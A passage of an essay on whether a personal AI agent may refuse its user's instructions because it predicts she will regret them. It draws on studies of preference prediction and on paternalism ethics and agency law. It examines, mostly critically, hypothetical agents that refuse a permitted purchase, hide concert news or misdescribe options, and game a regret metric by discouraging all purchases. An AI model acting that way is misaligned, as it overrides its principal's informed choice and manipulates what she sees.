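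Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data would not solve the problem. They also cite an earlier result that, even with this knowledge, whatever the agent does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse Mara, even though she seems contrived. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing any account of a person takes only two minus signs, which adds very little length to the program. One of the shortest explanations of all is that Mara wants exactly what she does and never errs.

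A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify her errors in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. Modeling this bias requires specifying how large it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the realistic account is longer, and they call this a conjecture. They prove the result about reversed values, given a reasonable programming language.

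Nobody believes in the perverse Mara, but we can reject her only by assuming something about people, because no record of Mara's purchases is evidence against her.

The result also does not rule out ordinary forecasting. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares two theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and anyone who only wants predictions can use either. Mara's answer at 9 am is behaviour like any other, so an agent could forecast it well without knowing which account of her values is true.

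The agent struggles when it has to judge whether Mara's midnight order or her morning answer shows what she values. Because of her instruction in January, it doesn't have to make that judgment for decisions about money. It would have to make it again if it tried to predict what a fully informed Mara would want.

### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for what an observer has to add. Two examples are that a complaint the next day is evidence of a mistake and that the January goal is sincere. People constantly judge one another irrational, and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

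However, they don't share all of them. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It also cites an experiment on a famous puzzle about risk, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. An agent that classes late-night spending as weakness may have learned to do so from its designers or its training data, while Mara might call the same spending spontaneity.

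Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings and tens, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his manner, that he has the four tens. She would call in either case. If we could see how she decides, we would know whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad.

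This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to work out for a human brain. An agent has weaker evidence of the same type. If Mara spent an hour comparing hotels and checking her balance before she placed Friday's order, the order looks more like a considered change of plan than if she had tapped the first link a friend sent.

An agent can also learn from observing the same person under different conditions. Alice would reveal her motive if she once played a hand with Bob's cards face up. The agent could compare what Mara buys at midnight with what she buys at breakfast, or with what she does when the full price is on the screen. These comparisons still rest on assumptions, such as that Mara's values don't change between midnight and breakfast.

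A designer may also let the model learn a person's biases instead of listing them beforehand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries this with simulated agents in a simple navigation task, and grants that a complete list of biases would work better if anyone had one. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt of this kind promising. It first models the person as rational apart from noise, then adjusts the model to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic errors. That starting point is also a normative assumption, though a mild one, and it rules out the perverse Mara.

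The agent can also ask the principal directly. McElfresh and colleagues describe a second hypothetical system that uses the same methods as the first, but only to choose questions. A 73-year-old man with lung cancer in remission records his wishes. Because his cancer may return, the system asks whether they would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month. His doctors see his answers but no predictions.

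When Mara's agent first noticed in March that she buys tickets with friends despite the savings goal, it could have asked her whether such weekends were supposed to count against the $12,000. Her answer would have been better evidence than any of the adjustments that lead to 70%, though the wording of the question might have influenced what she said.

### Predicting answers people have given

Doctors have long had to act on the wishes of patients who cannot state them. McElfresh and colleagues report that only about 30% of American adults take part in advance care planning. For the rest, a relative or friend usually decides. The paper describes it as well known that these proxies often go against what the patient wanted, most often by continuing treatment. Their errors matter for personal agents because proxies have far more information about the patient than most software has. But a proxy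 who can't bear to stop treatment may be acting more on her own wishes than on her reading of the patient's.

Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, a model to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tests the more basic question of whether language models change their advice when a patient's values are stated outright. Basu gave four models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5.

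Responses from all four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average their ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, or about half a point to a little over one point. When the patient's statement implied a clear direction, one model's ratings moved in that direction every time, while another's did so in only 62.5% of cases. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so a doctor's choice of model affected the rating more than the patient's stated values did.

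This was a pilot with 104 trials, and the models scored their own advice. A small shift may also sometimes be correct, if the medical facts leave little room for choice. But the result suggests checking how much a personal agent's predictions depend on its underlying model. Two agents with identical records of Mara might give different predictions because their models favor spending to different degrees.

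Researchers have also asked language models to stand in for individual survey respondents, as what are called "digital twins". In an early evaluation, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models profiles of real people and asked the models to predict which of two answers each person had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time, and GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. One dataset was much easier than the others because the correct answer often restated something in the profile. Without that dataset, the average is about 65%. On a set of opinion surveys, GPT-4 was right 63.5% of the time.

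Dong and colleagues blame much of this on profiles that contain too little information. Knowing that a man is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what he likes to drink. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but no model can work out a fact about someone that the profile neither states nor implies. A personal agent with two years of Mara's messages has much more information than a list of survey demographics would provide.

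On the opinion surveys, GPT-4 was more accurate when it gave a high certainty rating. It was right on 80% of the 480 answers, out of about 3,000, that it rated 80 or more out of 100 for certainty, and on 60% of the rest. Weaker models' ratings were a poor guide to which answers to trust. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when its rating was high.

Dong and colleagues then had people make the same predictions for 300 of the survey answers, with three annotators voting on each. The annotators were right 63% of the time and GPT-4 62%. Strangers given a short profile of someone predicted their answers about as well as the model did, and neither was accurate enough to justify refusing someone a purchase.

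These predictions all concern answers that people actually gave, mostly straight away. A model with a perfect score would correctly predict what Mara would say if surveyed at 11.40 pm, but the agent already has that answer.

### Predicting second thoughts

A few studies come closer because they wait for a second judgment. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to use people's quick reactions to predict what they would conclude after thinking. Because slow judgments are harder to collect than quick ones, they hoped to train a model on many quick judgments and only a few slow ones.

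The project collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people judged numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, working the answer out in their heads. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true, using a search engine and taking up to eight minutes in total. The algorithms had to predict a person's final answer. Some based their predictions on the judgments of people with similar patterns of answers, as a film recommender does.

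The Predicting Slow Judgments project had poor results, according to its report. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected, so there was little change to predict. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, so the algorithms could not exploit similarities among them. The median participant answered only five questions on each task, which is very little data for learning how a person judges. The web app that gathered the data has been discontinued, according to the *Predicting Slow Judgments* page of Ought, which ran the project jointly with the researchers.

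An agent for Mara would face a harder problem in one respect, because thinking for longer about the weekend could move her in either direction, while thinking for longer about the whale tends to move people towards the right answer. But the agent sees one person make thousands of decisions, whereas the 2018 project collected a few decisions from each of many people.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how judgments change in ordinary life. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks that prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ended, and again when they received an email that seemed to concern the same matter. They rated 71 conversations twice, with an average of 44 hours between ratings.

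Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. Trust was the only one of the five measures with a statistically significant shift (*p* = 0.045), which is weak evidence when five measures are tested. Accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose three times. Relevance ratings changed most often, in both directions.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the statistics. People mostly changed their minds because they had found something out, and time alone seems to have had less effect. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing and ended up with less food than she expected. If Mara is similar, her view of the weekend may change less after a night's sleep than the agent expects, and more once she sees her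 hotel bill.

None of these studies scores a prediction of what somebody would want after reflection. The 2018 project predicted second judgments, but about facts, and the 2026 project recorded second judgments about chatbot answers without predicting them. A proper test of Mara's agent would have it write down its probability at night, leave her order unchanged, and ask for her verdict in the morning before she had seen the number. It would take many such nights to learn whether the agent's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.

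### Guessing motives and misusing memories

Personal agents increasingly try to work out why their principals do things. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds explanations in layers. A language model first records plain observations of what a person does on her computer. It then groups observations that recur or seem to conflict, proposes a motive for each group, and repeats the process on the motives. If someone keeps switching note-taking apps, spends an hour on keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline, the model might conclude that she enjoys setting up systems more than using them.

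Zhao and colleagues compared the new method's conclusions with those of an earlier method, using 174 ratings on scales from −3 to 3. The new method scored much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). They also watched 12 people's computer use for at least four days each and let an agent propose actions based on what it had inferred. Participants rated these actions better than the alternatives at meeting their underlying needs, and equally useful in the short term.

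That is encouraging, but people easily agree with flattering or interesting stories about themselves, and deeper explanations go further beyond the evidence. Mara's agent might conclude from the tickets, a quiet calendar and her late messages that she buys concert tickets when she is lonely. She might accept this, but it could still be false. It would also be hard to refute, because the same records would fit someone who simply loves live music.

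An accurate memory can also cause harm if the agent applies it to the wrong request. If a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to, an assistant that remembers the preference may offer dance tracks. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested this with 953 cases that they generated with a language model and checked by hand. In the simplest version, a model saw one stored preference and one request and had to decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer.

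When the right decision was to ignore the preference, people got it right 86% of the time. The models did so 6% to 38% of the time (12% for GPT-5), even though they were instructed to judge whether the memory applied. When the models saw several irrelevant preferences at once, no model dismissed them all in more than 12% of cases, while people did so in 75%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the smallest model they tested scored lowest on single preferences. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the cases are artificial.

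One remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if she had wanted a known preference to apply. For example, a user who wanted music with a strong beat at bedtime would probably have said so. This method resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases collected from a commercial assistant.

Mara's savings goal could also influence choices where it doesn't belong. If she asks for a train to her grandmother's funeral, an agent that remembers the $12,000 goal may offer her the slow one at 5 am to save money. The goal is relevant to the concert weekend, but the agent may count it more than once. It has already doubled the odds of regret because the purchase conflicts with the goal. Its profile of Mara may also contain a note that she is trying to be careful with money, which it wrote in January because of that same goal. If it treated the note as fresh evidence and doubled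 the odds again, its estimate of the chance of regret would rise from 70% to 82% without any new information about her.

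## Soft and hard paternalism

A reliable prediction that Mara would reject the weekend does not settle whether her agent may refuse to buy it. The obvious objection is that refusing would be paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will make her better off or promote her interests or values.

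Interference is the hardest of these to establish. A friend who declines to lend Mara $900 does not interfere with her, because the money is his, but her agent would be withholding her own money. If she can still buy the tickets on her phone in two minutes, the refusal is a small obstacle, but if the agent has also locked her card, she can't go. Dworkin counts omissions as well as acts, so the agent's refusal can count as interference even if it consists of doing nothing. He leaves some cases open, such as a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself.

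Mara has not consented to being refused, but the agent's reason for refusing may be harder to check. If the agent's maker programmed it to refuse late-night purchases because they lead to refund disputes, a refusal would interfere with Mara but would not be paternalistic, since it would not be for her sake.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's test

In John Stuart Mill's best-known example, quoted at length in Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism*, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill allows no more than a warning, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children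 and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Mara's agent has time to warn her, and it isn't certain that she will regret the weekend, so by Mill's rule it should warn her and then buy the tickets. Anyone who wants it to refuse has to argue that Mara, at 11.40 pm with her friends' messages coming in, is too excited to think.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned exceptions of this kind into a test of voluntariness. In a 1971 article that Ben-Moshe quotes, he lists what can make an action less than fully voluntary, including compulsion, misinformation, impetuousness, clouded judgment and immature or defective reasoning. A fully chosen action comes from deliberation, which takes time, information and a clear head. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice falls short in these ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Feinberg's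 view as allowing others to inform the person or point out faults in her reasoning, but requiring them to respect what she then voluntarily decides. A soft paternalist would therefore let the man on the bridge cross if he knows its condition and wants to die. A hard paternalist might still hold him back, because hard paternalism sometimes permits interference with voluntary choices.

Few purchases would pass a strict version of this test. People buy coffee, shoes and train tickets without much deliberation, and an agent that waited until they were thinking perfectly clearly would interrupt them constantly. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) sets a more practical standard, which is whether the person chose in "a substantially voluntary way". To apply it, Mara's agent could check whether she knows the full price and how long she spent deciding, or it could ask her.

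Predicted regret is not on Feinberg's list and should not be, because people often regret things they did voluntarily. Mara regretted 12 of her 20 late-night purchases, but the record contains no evidence that she was confused when she made them. If the agent treated likely regret as proof of clouded judgment, it could describe any refusal as soft paternalism. The lawyer and philosopher Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg himself similarly stretched the definition of soft paternalism until it justified restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

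Many writers also use "soft paternalism" to mean mild pressure, such as a reminder or a convenient default. In Feinberg's sense, a bystander who drags the man off the bridge is acting softly, despite using force, if the man did not know the danger. If Mara is well informed and her agent quietly filters concert news out of her messages, its paternalism is hard even though it uses no force. Feinberg's sense is more useful for judging an agent because it depends on how the principal made her choice, whereas a method may seem gentle only because she doesn't notice it.

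### Acting on the principal's own standard

Ben-Moshe compares two patients to show why it might matter whose values the paternalist serves. In the first case, a doctor gives a Jehovah's Witness blood against the patient's wishes because their society considers such religious beliefs mistaken. In the second, Mr. R. breaks his neck and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks the hospital to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the hospital should refuse his request because the trauma has separated him from the values he has long lived by.

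The intern's reasoning is what Ben-Moshe calls internal paternalism, which corrects a person by the judgments she would make herself under suitable conditions, while the doctor's is external. Ben-Moshe considers internal paternalism easier to justify, especially if the person could come to accept the correction through reasoning rather than some nonrational change. Mara's agent would be practising internal paternalism if it refused her because of the 70%. Her January goal is the same kind of evidence as Mr. R.'s remark to his wife, since both show what the person valued before.

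One could even deny that this is paternalism. The agent doesn't impose anyone else's values on Mara, and she would presumably agree to its refusal if she were thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument that we might all agree to a law forcing us to wear seat belts, because we know we give too little weight to future benefits.

But Dworkin offers this agreement as a possible justification for paternalism, not as proof that the law isn't paternalistic. His definition also covers acts meant to promote a person's own values. Ben-Moshe counts internal paternalism as paternalism too, because it promotes someone's autonomy by limiting her liberty or interfering with her decision.

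A more basic problem with appealing to what Mara would agree to is that hypothetical consent is not consent. A neighbour who takes her car because he is sure she would have lent it has still taken it without permission, even if he is right. Consent lets her decide what others may do with what is hers, and she can withhold it for a bad reason or for none. We rely on what an unconscious patient would have agreed to because nobody can ask her, but the agent can ask Mara, who has just told it to buy.

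The agent's 70% is only the chance that Mara would reject the purchase, so it would also need to predict whether she would consent to a refusal. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that she would approve of the refusal if she rejected the purchase, and no chance if she were happy with it. The chance that she would consent is then about 47%. On the same assumption about the case where she is happy with the purchase, the chance of consent exceeds 50% only if the two-thirds figure rises above about 71%. So even someone who accepts hypothetical consent could not use this prediction to show that she would probably consent.

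### The agent's judgment in place of hers

Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist tries to "take over or control" what another person is entitled to judge and do for herself. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops this into a rational-will view, on which the paternalist substitutes his judgment for the other person's, believing his is better on the matter at hand. He need not think she is childish or incompetent. For example, a financial expert may act paternalistically towards someone who is merely competent with money.

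The view explains why consent removes the charge of paternalism. If Mara agrees to a refusal, her own judgment supports it, even if the agent still thinks it knows better. A predicted verdict cannot do this, because the agent produces the prediction. Ben-Moshe would reply that an internal paternalist replaces Mara's present judgment with Mara's own better judgment. That reply would work if the agent had access to her better judgment, but it has only an estimate, which depends on which purchases and features somebody chose to count.

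According to Cholbi, giving someone reasons usually avoids paternalism because it lets her exercise her own judgment. But reasons can be presented in a way that leaves her little room to think. If the agent sent Mara 14 arguments for saving while a timer counted down, it would still be persuading her, but would show little confidence in her ability to decide.

Cholbi also ranks paternalistic acts by which part of a person's decision-making they affect. In his example in *Identity Threat*, Tina wants her sister Ursula to attend Cachet University instead of the less demanding Middling. Tina could throw away Middling's brochures so that Ursula hardly considers it, exaggerate the nightlife near Cachet, or post Ursula's application to Middling late. Cholbi thinks Ursula has most reason to resent Tina throwing away the brochures, because this affects what Ursula can come to care about. He considers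 the exaggeration less serious because it affects how she weighs options she already knows, and the late application least serious because it affects only her ability to carry out a choice she has made.

The agent could likewise refuse to pay for the weekend, describe the seats as worse than they are, or hide the tour announcement. The refusal is the most visible, but Cholbi's ranking makes it the least objectionable as paternalism. This seems right for software that controls much of what its principal sees, because a refusal leaves Mara able to object, which she can't do if she never hears of the concert.

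However, Cholbi's mildest category covers quite different acts. His example in the 2016 paper is a mother who hides an invitation to a bar from her adult child, who has already decided not to drink. The mother protects her child's aim, whereas Tina defeats Ursula's. The agent's refusal resembles the mother's act if Mara's order was a lapse from her savings goal, but Tina's if Mara had changed her mind about the goal. The agent may not be able to tell from its records which happened.

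### When predicted regret becomes hard paternalism

Suppose the agent does everything a soft paternalist would want. It tells Mara that the hotel costs extra, shows her how the weekend would affect her January goal, and asks her to wait ten minutes. She reads this, waits, and tells it to buy. She understands the choice and isn't acting on impulse, so if the agent still refuses because it expects her to regret the weekend, it is a hard paternalist.

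The agent's refusal is still hard paternalism even though it serves Mara's values. Hard paternalism means interfering with a person's informed and voluntary choice for her own good, whatever standard of her good the interferer uses. If Mara regrets the weekend on Saturday, she may have changed her mind or weighed things badly, but neither would show that Friday's choice wasn't hers. Because the agent is serving her own values, its refusal is less of an imposition than the doctor's transfusion, which is a reason to judge it more leniently.

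Ben-Moshe agrees that overriding Mr. R. looks like hard paternalism on the usual definition, but suggests broadening the definition of soft paternalism to include it. Ben-Moshe argues that a choice is not fully a person's own if it falls short of what her true or ideal self would choose. An agent guided by reflective wishes overrides its principal only when it thinks her idealized self would disagree with her, so on this broader definition all its overrides would be attempts at soft paternalism. The distinction between soft and hard paternalism would then no longer protect her from an agent that was confident in its predictions.

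But Ben-Moshe holds that if Mr. R. talks his situation through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. A decision about buying a ticket needs far less time than one about a ventilator, and ten minutes with the figures may be enough. So even under Ben-Moshe's broader definition, the agent should give way quite soon.

### Conly's case for coercion

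Some philosophers openly accept hard paternalism. Sarah Conly, whose position Ben-Moshe and Cholbi both discuss, defends coercion when people choose means that will defeat their own ends. She opposes forcing anyone to pursue goals that others think objectively good, and says interference must reflect people's "actual values, not the values we might like them to have".

Conly's argument is serious. If a woman wants to be safe but does not bother with a seat belt, a warning may leave her no safer, and it would be strange to let her die out of respect for reasoning that was failing her. We also cannot answer Conly by saying that whatever an autonomous person chooses is good for her. Kious, in *Respect for autonomy*, argues that people can be wrong about their own good even when it seems to depend only on their aims, and gives the example of a diabetic who refuses insulin.

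Mara set the savings goal herself and the effect of the $900 is easy to calculate, which seems to favour Conly. But the concert is another thing she wants, not a mistaken means of saving. A seat belt law helps someone who prefers safety to convenience, whereas an agent that refuses Mara has to decide that she prefers saving to this concert, and her latest instruction suggests otherwise. Conly's principle would more clearly support blocking a purchase from a reseller who charges $200 extra for the same seats, since Mara presumably does not want to overpay.

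Paternalists can also make mistakes. If the agent refused 100 purchases, each with a 70% chance of regret, it would on average block 30 that Mara would not have regretted. A government that requires seat belts can draw on accident statistics from a whole population, while the agent has only 20 purchases to go on. This reply to Conly gets weaker as predictions improve. An agent that was right 99 times in 100 would rarely block a purchase by mistake, but many people would still object to its refusals.

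Cholbi explains why they might. He accepts that we sometimes have good evidence that a person's reasoning is faulty. But he thinks respecting her means honouring a boundary between her decisions and ours, and presuming that she has adequate reasons for her ends even when those reasons wouldn't persuade us. Paternalism can still be justified if its benefit is large enough to outweigh the disrespect, but protecting 7.5% of a savings target seems too small a benefit. The presumption would be weaker in a case of akrasia, where Mara believed as she typed the order that she should not be buying the tickets.

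Letting people make their own mistakes also has some value. Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. He also opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, since that would end their freedom to make further choices. Mara's weekend leaves that freedom intact. If she is short of money in December, she may learn something about how she spends, and an agent that catches every poor purchase would leave her with little practice in judging them. Still, she may learn nothing and make the same mistake next October. The stronger reason for leaving the decision to her is that it concerns her own life and money.

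### Mistaking one's own ideals for someone else's

The argument for internal paternalism depends on keeping other people's values out of the prediction. Ben-Moshe warns that a paternalist should constantly ask whether he is projecting his own values onto the other person. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment on such projection, in which some subjects, called Choice Architects, decided which options other subjects could choose from. Each option paid one sum that day and another half a year later, and taking more money early reduced the total.

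In a task designed by Ambuehl and colleagues, Choice Architects could help a chooser without restricting the options, by writing a message or marking an option as inadvisable. Removing an option could not spare the chooser effort or temptation, because each chooser ranked all three options before learning which were available. Even so, when one option paid nothing now and 15 later, 15% of Choice Architects withheld the option of 2 now and 9 later, and 31% withheld 4 now and 2 later. They generally believed these restrictions helped the chooser.

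Choice Architects imposed slightly more patience when even the earlier payment was delayed. They would have intervened much less in that case if they had been protecting people from the temptation of immediate money. Patient Choice Architects also imposed more patience than impatient ones did, so they were not trying to stop others from making their own mistakes. Ambuehl and colleagues call this ideals-projective paternalism. The same pattern appeared in the Choice Architects' views on policy, where lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

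The Choice Architects paid some attention to the choosers' own views, imposing substantially more patience on those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content. But they wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did. Patient Choice Architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, but because of this assumption they did not expect their limits to affect choosers more often.

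A designer who saves carefully could make the same mistake. He might think an agent that blocks late-night purchases would rarely bother anyone, because he seldom makes them himself and assumes most users are like him. But the subjects in this experiment chose for strangers, and had much less information about them than Mara's agent has about her.

Giving paternalists more information may not stop them from relying on their own preferences. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports an experiment in which some Choice Architects learned what the other person preferred before deciding which option to impose. They used this information, but relied on their own preference to a similar extent. They were also more likely to impose an option without risk, even after accounting for their own preference for it. An agent whose designers shared this tendency might treat keeping the money as the safe choice,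 although the principal would then risk missing the band's last tour.

### How people receive help they did not ask for

In the field study *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about AI assistants that took different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted "soft paternalism" but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions. Mihale-Wilson contrasts the two, so "soft" here seems to mean mild intervention, whether or not the user's choice was voluntary. The result doesn't show that people accept soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense. It is also weak evidence about refusals, because an autonomous assistant does more than its user asked, while an agent that turns Mara down does less.

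People resisted autonomous actions even though they did not always feel that these reduced their autonomy. They may have had other reasons, such as fear of errors. In a companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 272 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios and chose partial delegation most often. Mara could similarly want to let her agent find tickets and add up the costs, but decide for herself whether to go.

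How people react to unrequested help also depends on what it implies about them. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* describes an online experiment in which 135 people responded to written scenarios. They were less willing to accept help they had not requested because it threatened their self-image more than requested help did, especially when the task mattered to their identity. If Mara has followed the band since school, a lecture about the tickets may offend her more than one about a blender.

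Her annoyance would at least show that she had noticed. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises the concern that people may not notice when an opaque AI system restricts them, and so may never resist. An agent that hid the tour announcement would get no complaints about it, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that users approve.

### Assistants built for flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose building AI systems that actively support human flourishing rather than only following instructions safely. They use "flourishing" broadly, to cover health, meaning, character, close relationships and satisfaction with life. They recognize that such a system could become paternalistic if it contained hidden values and pushed users towards them.

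Their answer is that users should decide what the system pursues. They call it "consented guidance" when users authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else defines or enforces those goals. Other users could choose a system that only follows instructions. The permission then comes from the user, as the rational-will view requires, but a general permission leaves a lot for the agent to interpret. When Mara asked for help with saving, she authorized some guidance but did not say whether that included refusing her. An agent that assumes it did is again relying on what she would have agreed to.

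Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more specific proposal for language models that give people emotional support and everyday advice. Providers would offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being and let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. As a concierge, Mara's agent would buy the weekend tickets. As a collaborator, it would think the decision through with her. As a coach, it would challenge her and briefly explain why, referring to the goal she had stated. She could overrule the coach, so it would still buy the tickets if she insisted, as Feinberg's soft paternalist would.

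Anderson and colleagues suggest judging whether this mode works by asking users, days or weeks later, about outcomes such as regret. This would correct some of the bias in Mara's record if the questions also covered purchases she gave up. If they covered only what she bought, an agent trained to reduce regret could improve its score by discouraging her from buying anything.

These proposals also raise the question of who has the standing to guide someone for her own good. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent, a therapist and a mentor, who earn trust by saying things we may not want to hear. But a parent has responsibilities towards a child that a company doesn't have towards an adult customer, and people can usually choose their therapists and mentors and argue with them. Being right doesn't give someone that standing either. In Cholbi's example, Ursula may admit that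 Tina knows more about universities without accepting that Tina is entitled to steer her.

Ben-Moshe gives conditions for doctors that could also apply to agents. A doctor who practises internal paternalism should know the patient well, or rely on someone who does, and should deliberate with him at length before or after acting. She should be wary of imposing her own values and keep explaining her reasoning to others who can hold her to account. Mara's agent may know her spending better than most doctors know their patients, and it can discuss the weekend with her for as long as she likes. Showing that its values are not its maker's is harder, and it may not have to explain its reasoning to anyone at midnight.

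The companies that make these agents have their own interests. A company that profits from ticket sales has a reason to conclude that concerts help its users flourish, while one that sells savings accounts has a reason to conclude that they don't. Letting Mara opt in reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer users. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and want these design choices audited too. If the company calls its coach "recommended" and its concierge "basic", many people will choose the coach without thinking about whether they want one.

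## What the law allows those who act on another's presumed wishes

People have long relied on others to spend their money and sign their contracts, so the law has rules about how far a representative may act on a guess about what someone wants. The rules differ for agents in the legal sense, for people who decide for someone who can't, and for trustees and others with wide discretion. They were made for human representatives, but they show what Mara could expect from a person doing her agent's job.

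### Agents and instructions

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. A restatement is a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, but it isn't binding. Under these rules, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under her control. He has authority to do something if he reasonably believes that she wishes him to do it, and that belief must be based on what she has conveyed to him.

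Section 2.02, which Open Casebook quotes, extends an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. A person asked to repair your brakes may presumably order the parts, but may not open a laboratory to develop better brakes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an employer who tells her assistant at 3 pm to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He pays FedEx $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. He probably had the authority, because she stressed the urgency and set no limit on the price. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai) gives a similar example in which the employer sets a limit of $100. An assistant who spent $150 would exceed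 his authority and have to pay the other $50 himself.

Mara's agent might argue that section 2.02 supports a refusal, since the $12,000 is one of her objectives and the concert would set it back. But the agent must have a reasonable understanding of her objectives when it acts, and by then it has Friday's order, which is newer and much more specific than January's goal. Section 8.09 also requires an agent to comply with all lawful instructions about its actions for the principal, and makes no exception for instructions the principal will probably regret.

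Section 3.09 does require the agent to consider what his principal would say now, because his authority ends once new circumstances should reasonably lead him to conclude that she would no longer assent. Suppose Mara had told her agent in March to buy the tickets as soon as they went on sale, and then lost her job in August. The agent should not buy them in October without checking with her. But on that Friday the rule doesn't end his authority, because her order is a minute old and nothing has happened since she gave it.

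*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that the duty of loyalty lets the agent make Mara's decisions for her, even though section 8.01 requires an agent to act "for the principal's benefit" and the purchase may not benefit her. DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries are substitutes who decide what is best for someone. An agent must therefore interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. Loyalty still prevents Mara's agent from serving himself or a rival at her expense.

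DeMott illustrates the importance of control with *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 US Supreme Court case. California's officials had declined to defend a ballot initiative banning same-sex marriage, so its sponsors tried to defend it on appeal and claimed to be agents of the state. The Court disagreed, partly because the sponsors "answer to no one" and chose their own arguments. An agent that answered only to its model of Mara's idealized self would have a similar problem, because she could not give it orders, even though it might predict her views very well.

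The principal is also the first person to review an agent's work. She can give him new instructions or dismiss him, even if she agreed not to. The main exceptions are powers that secure a debt or some other interest of the agent or a third person, and certain proxies for voting shares. Mara therefore couldn't use an ordinary agency agreement to give someone irrevocable authority over her spending for her own good, at least while she can still manage it herself.

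### When the principal cannot decide

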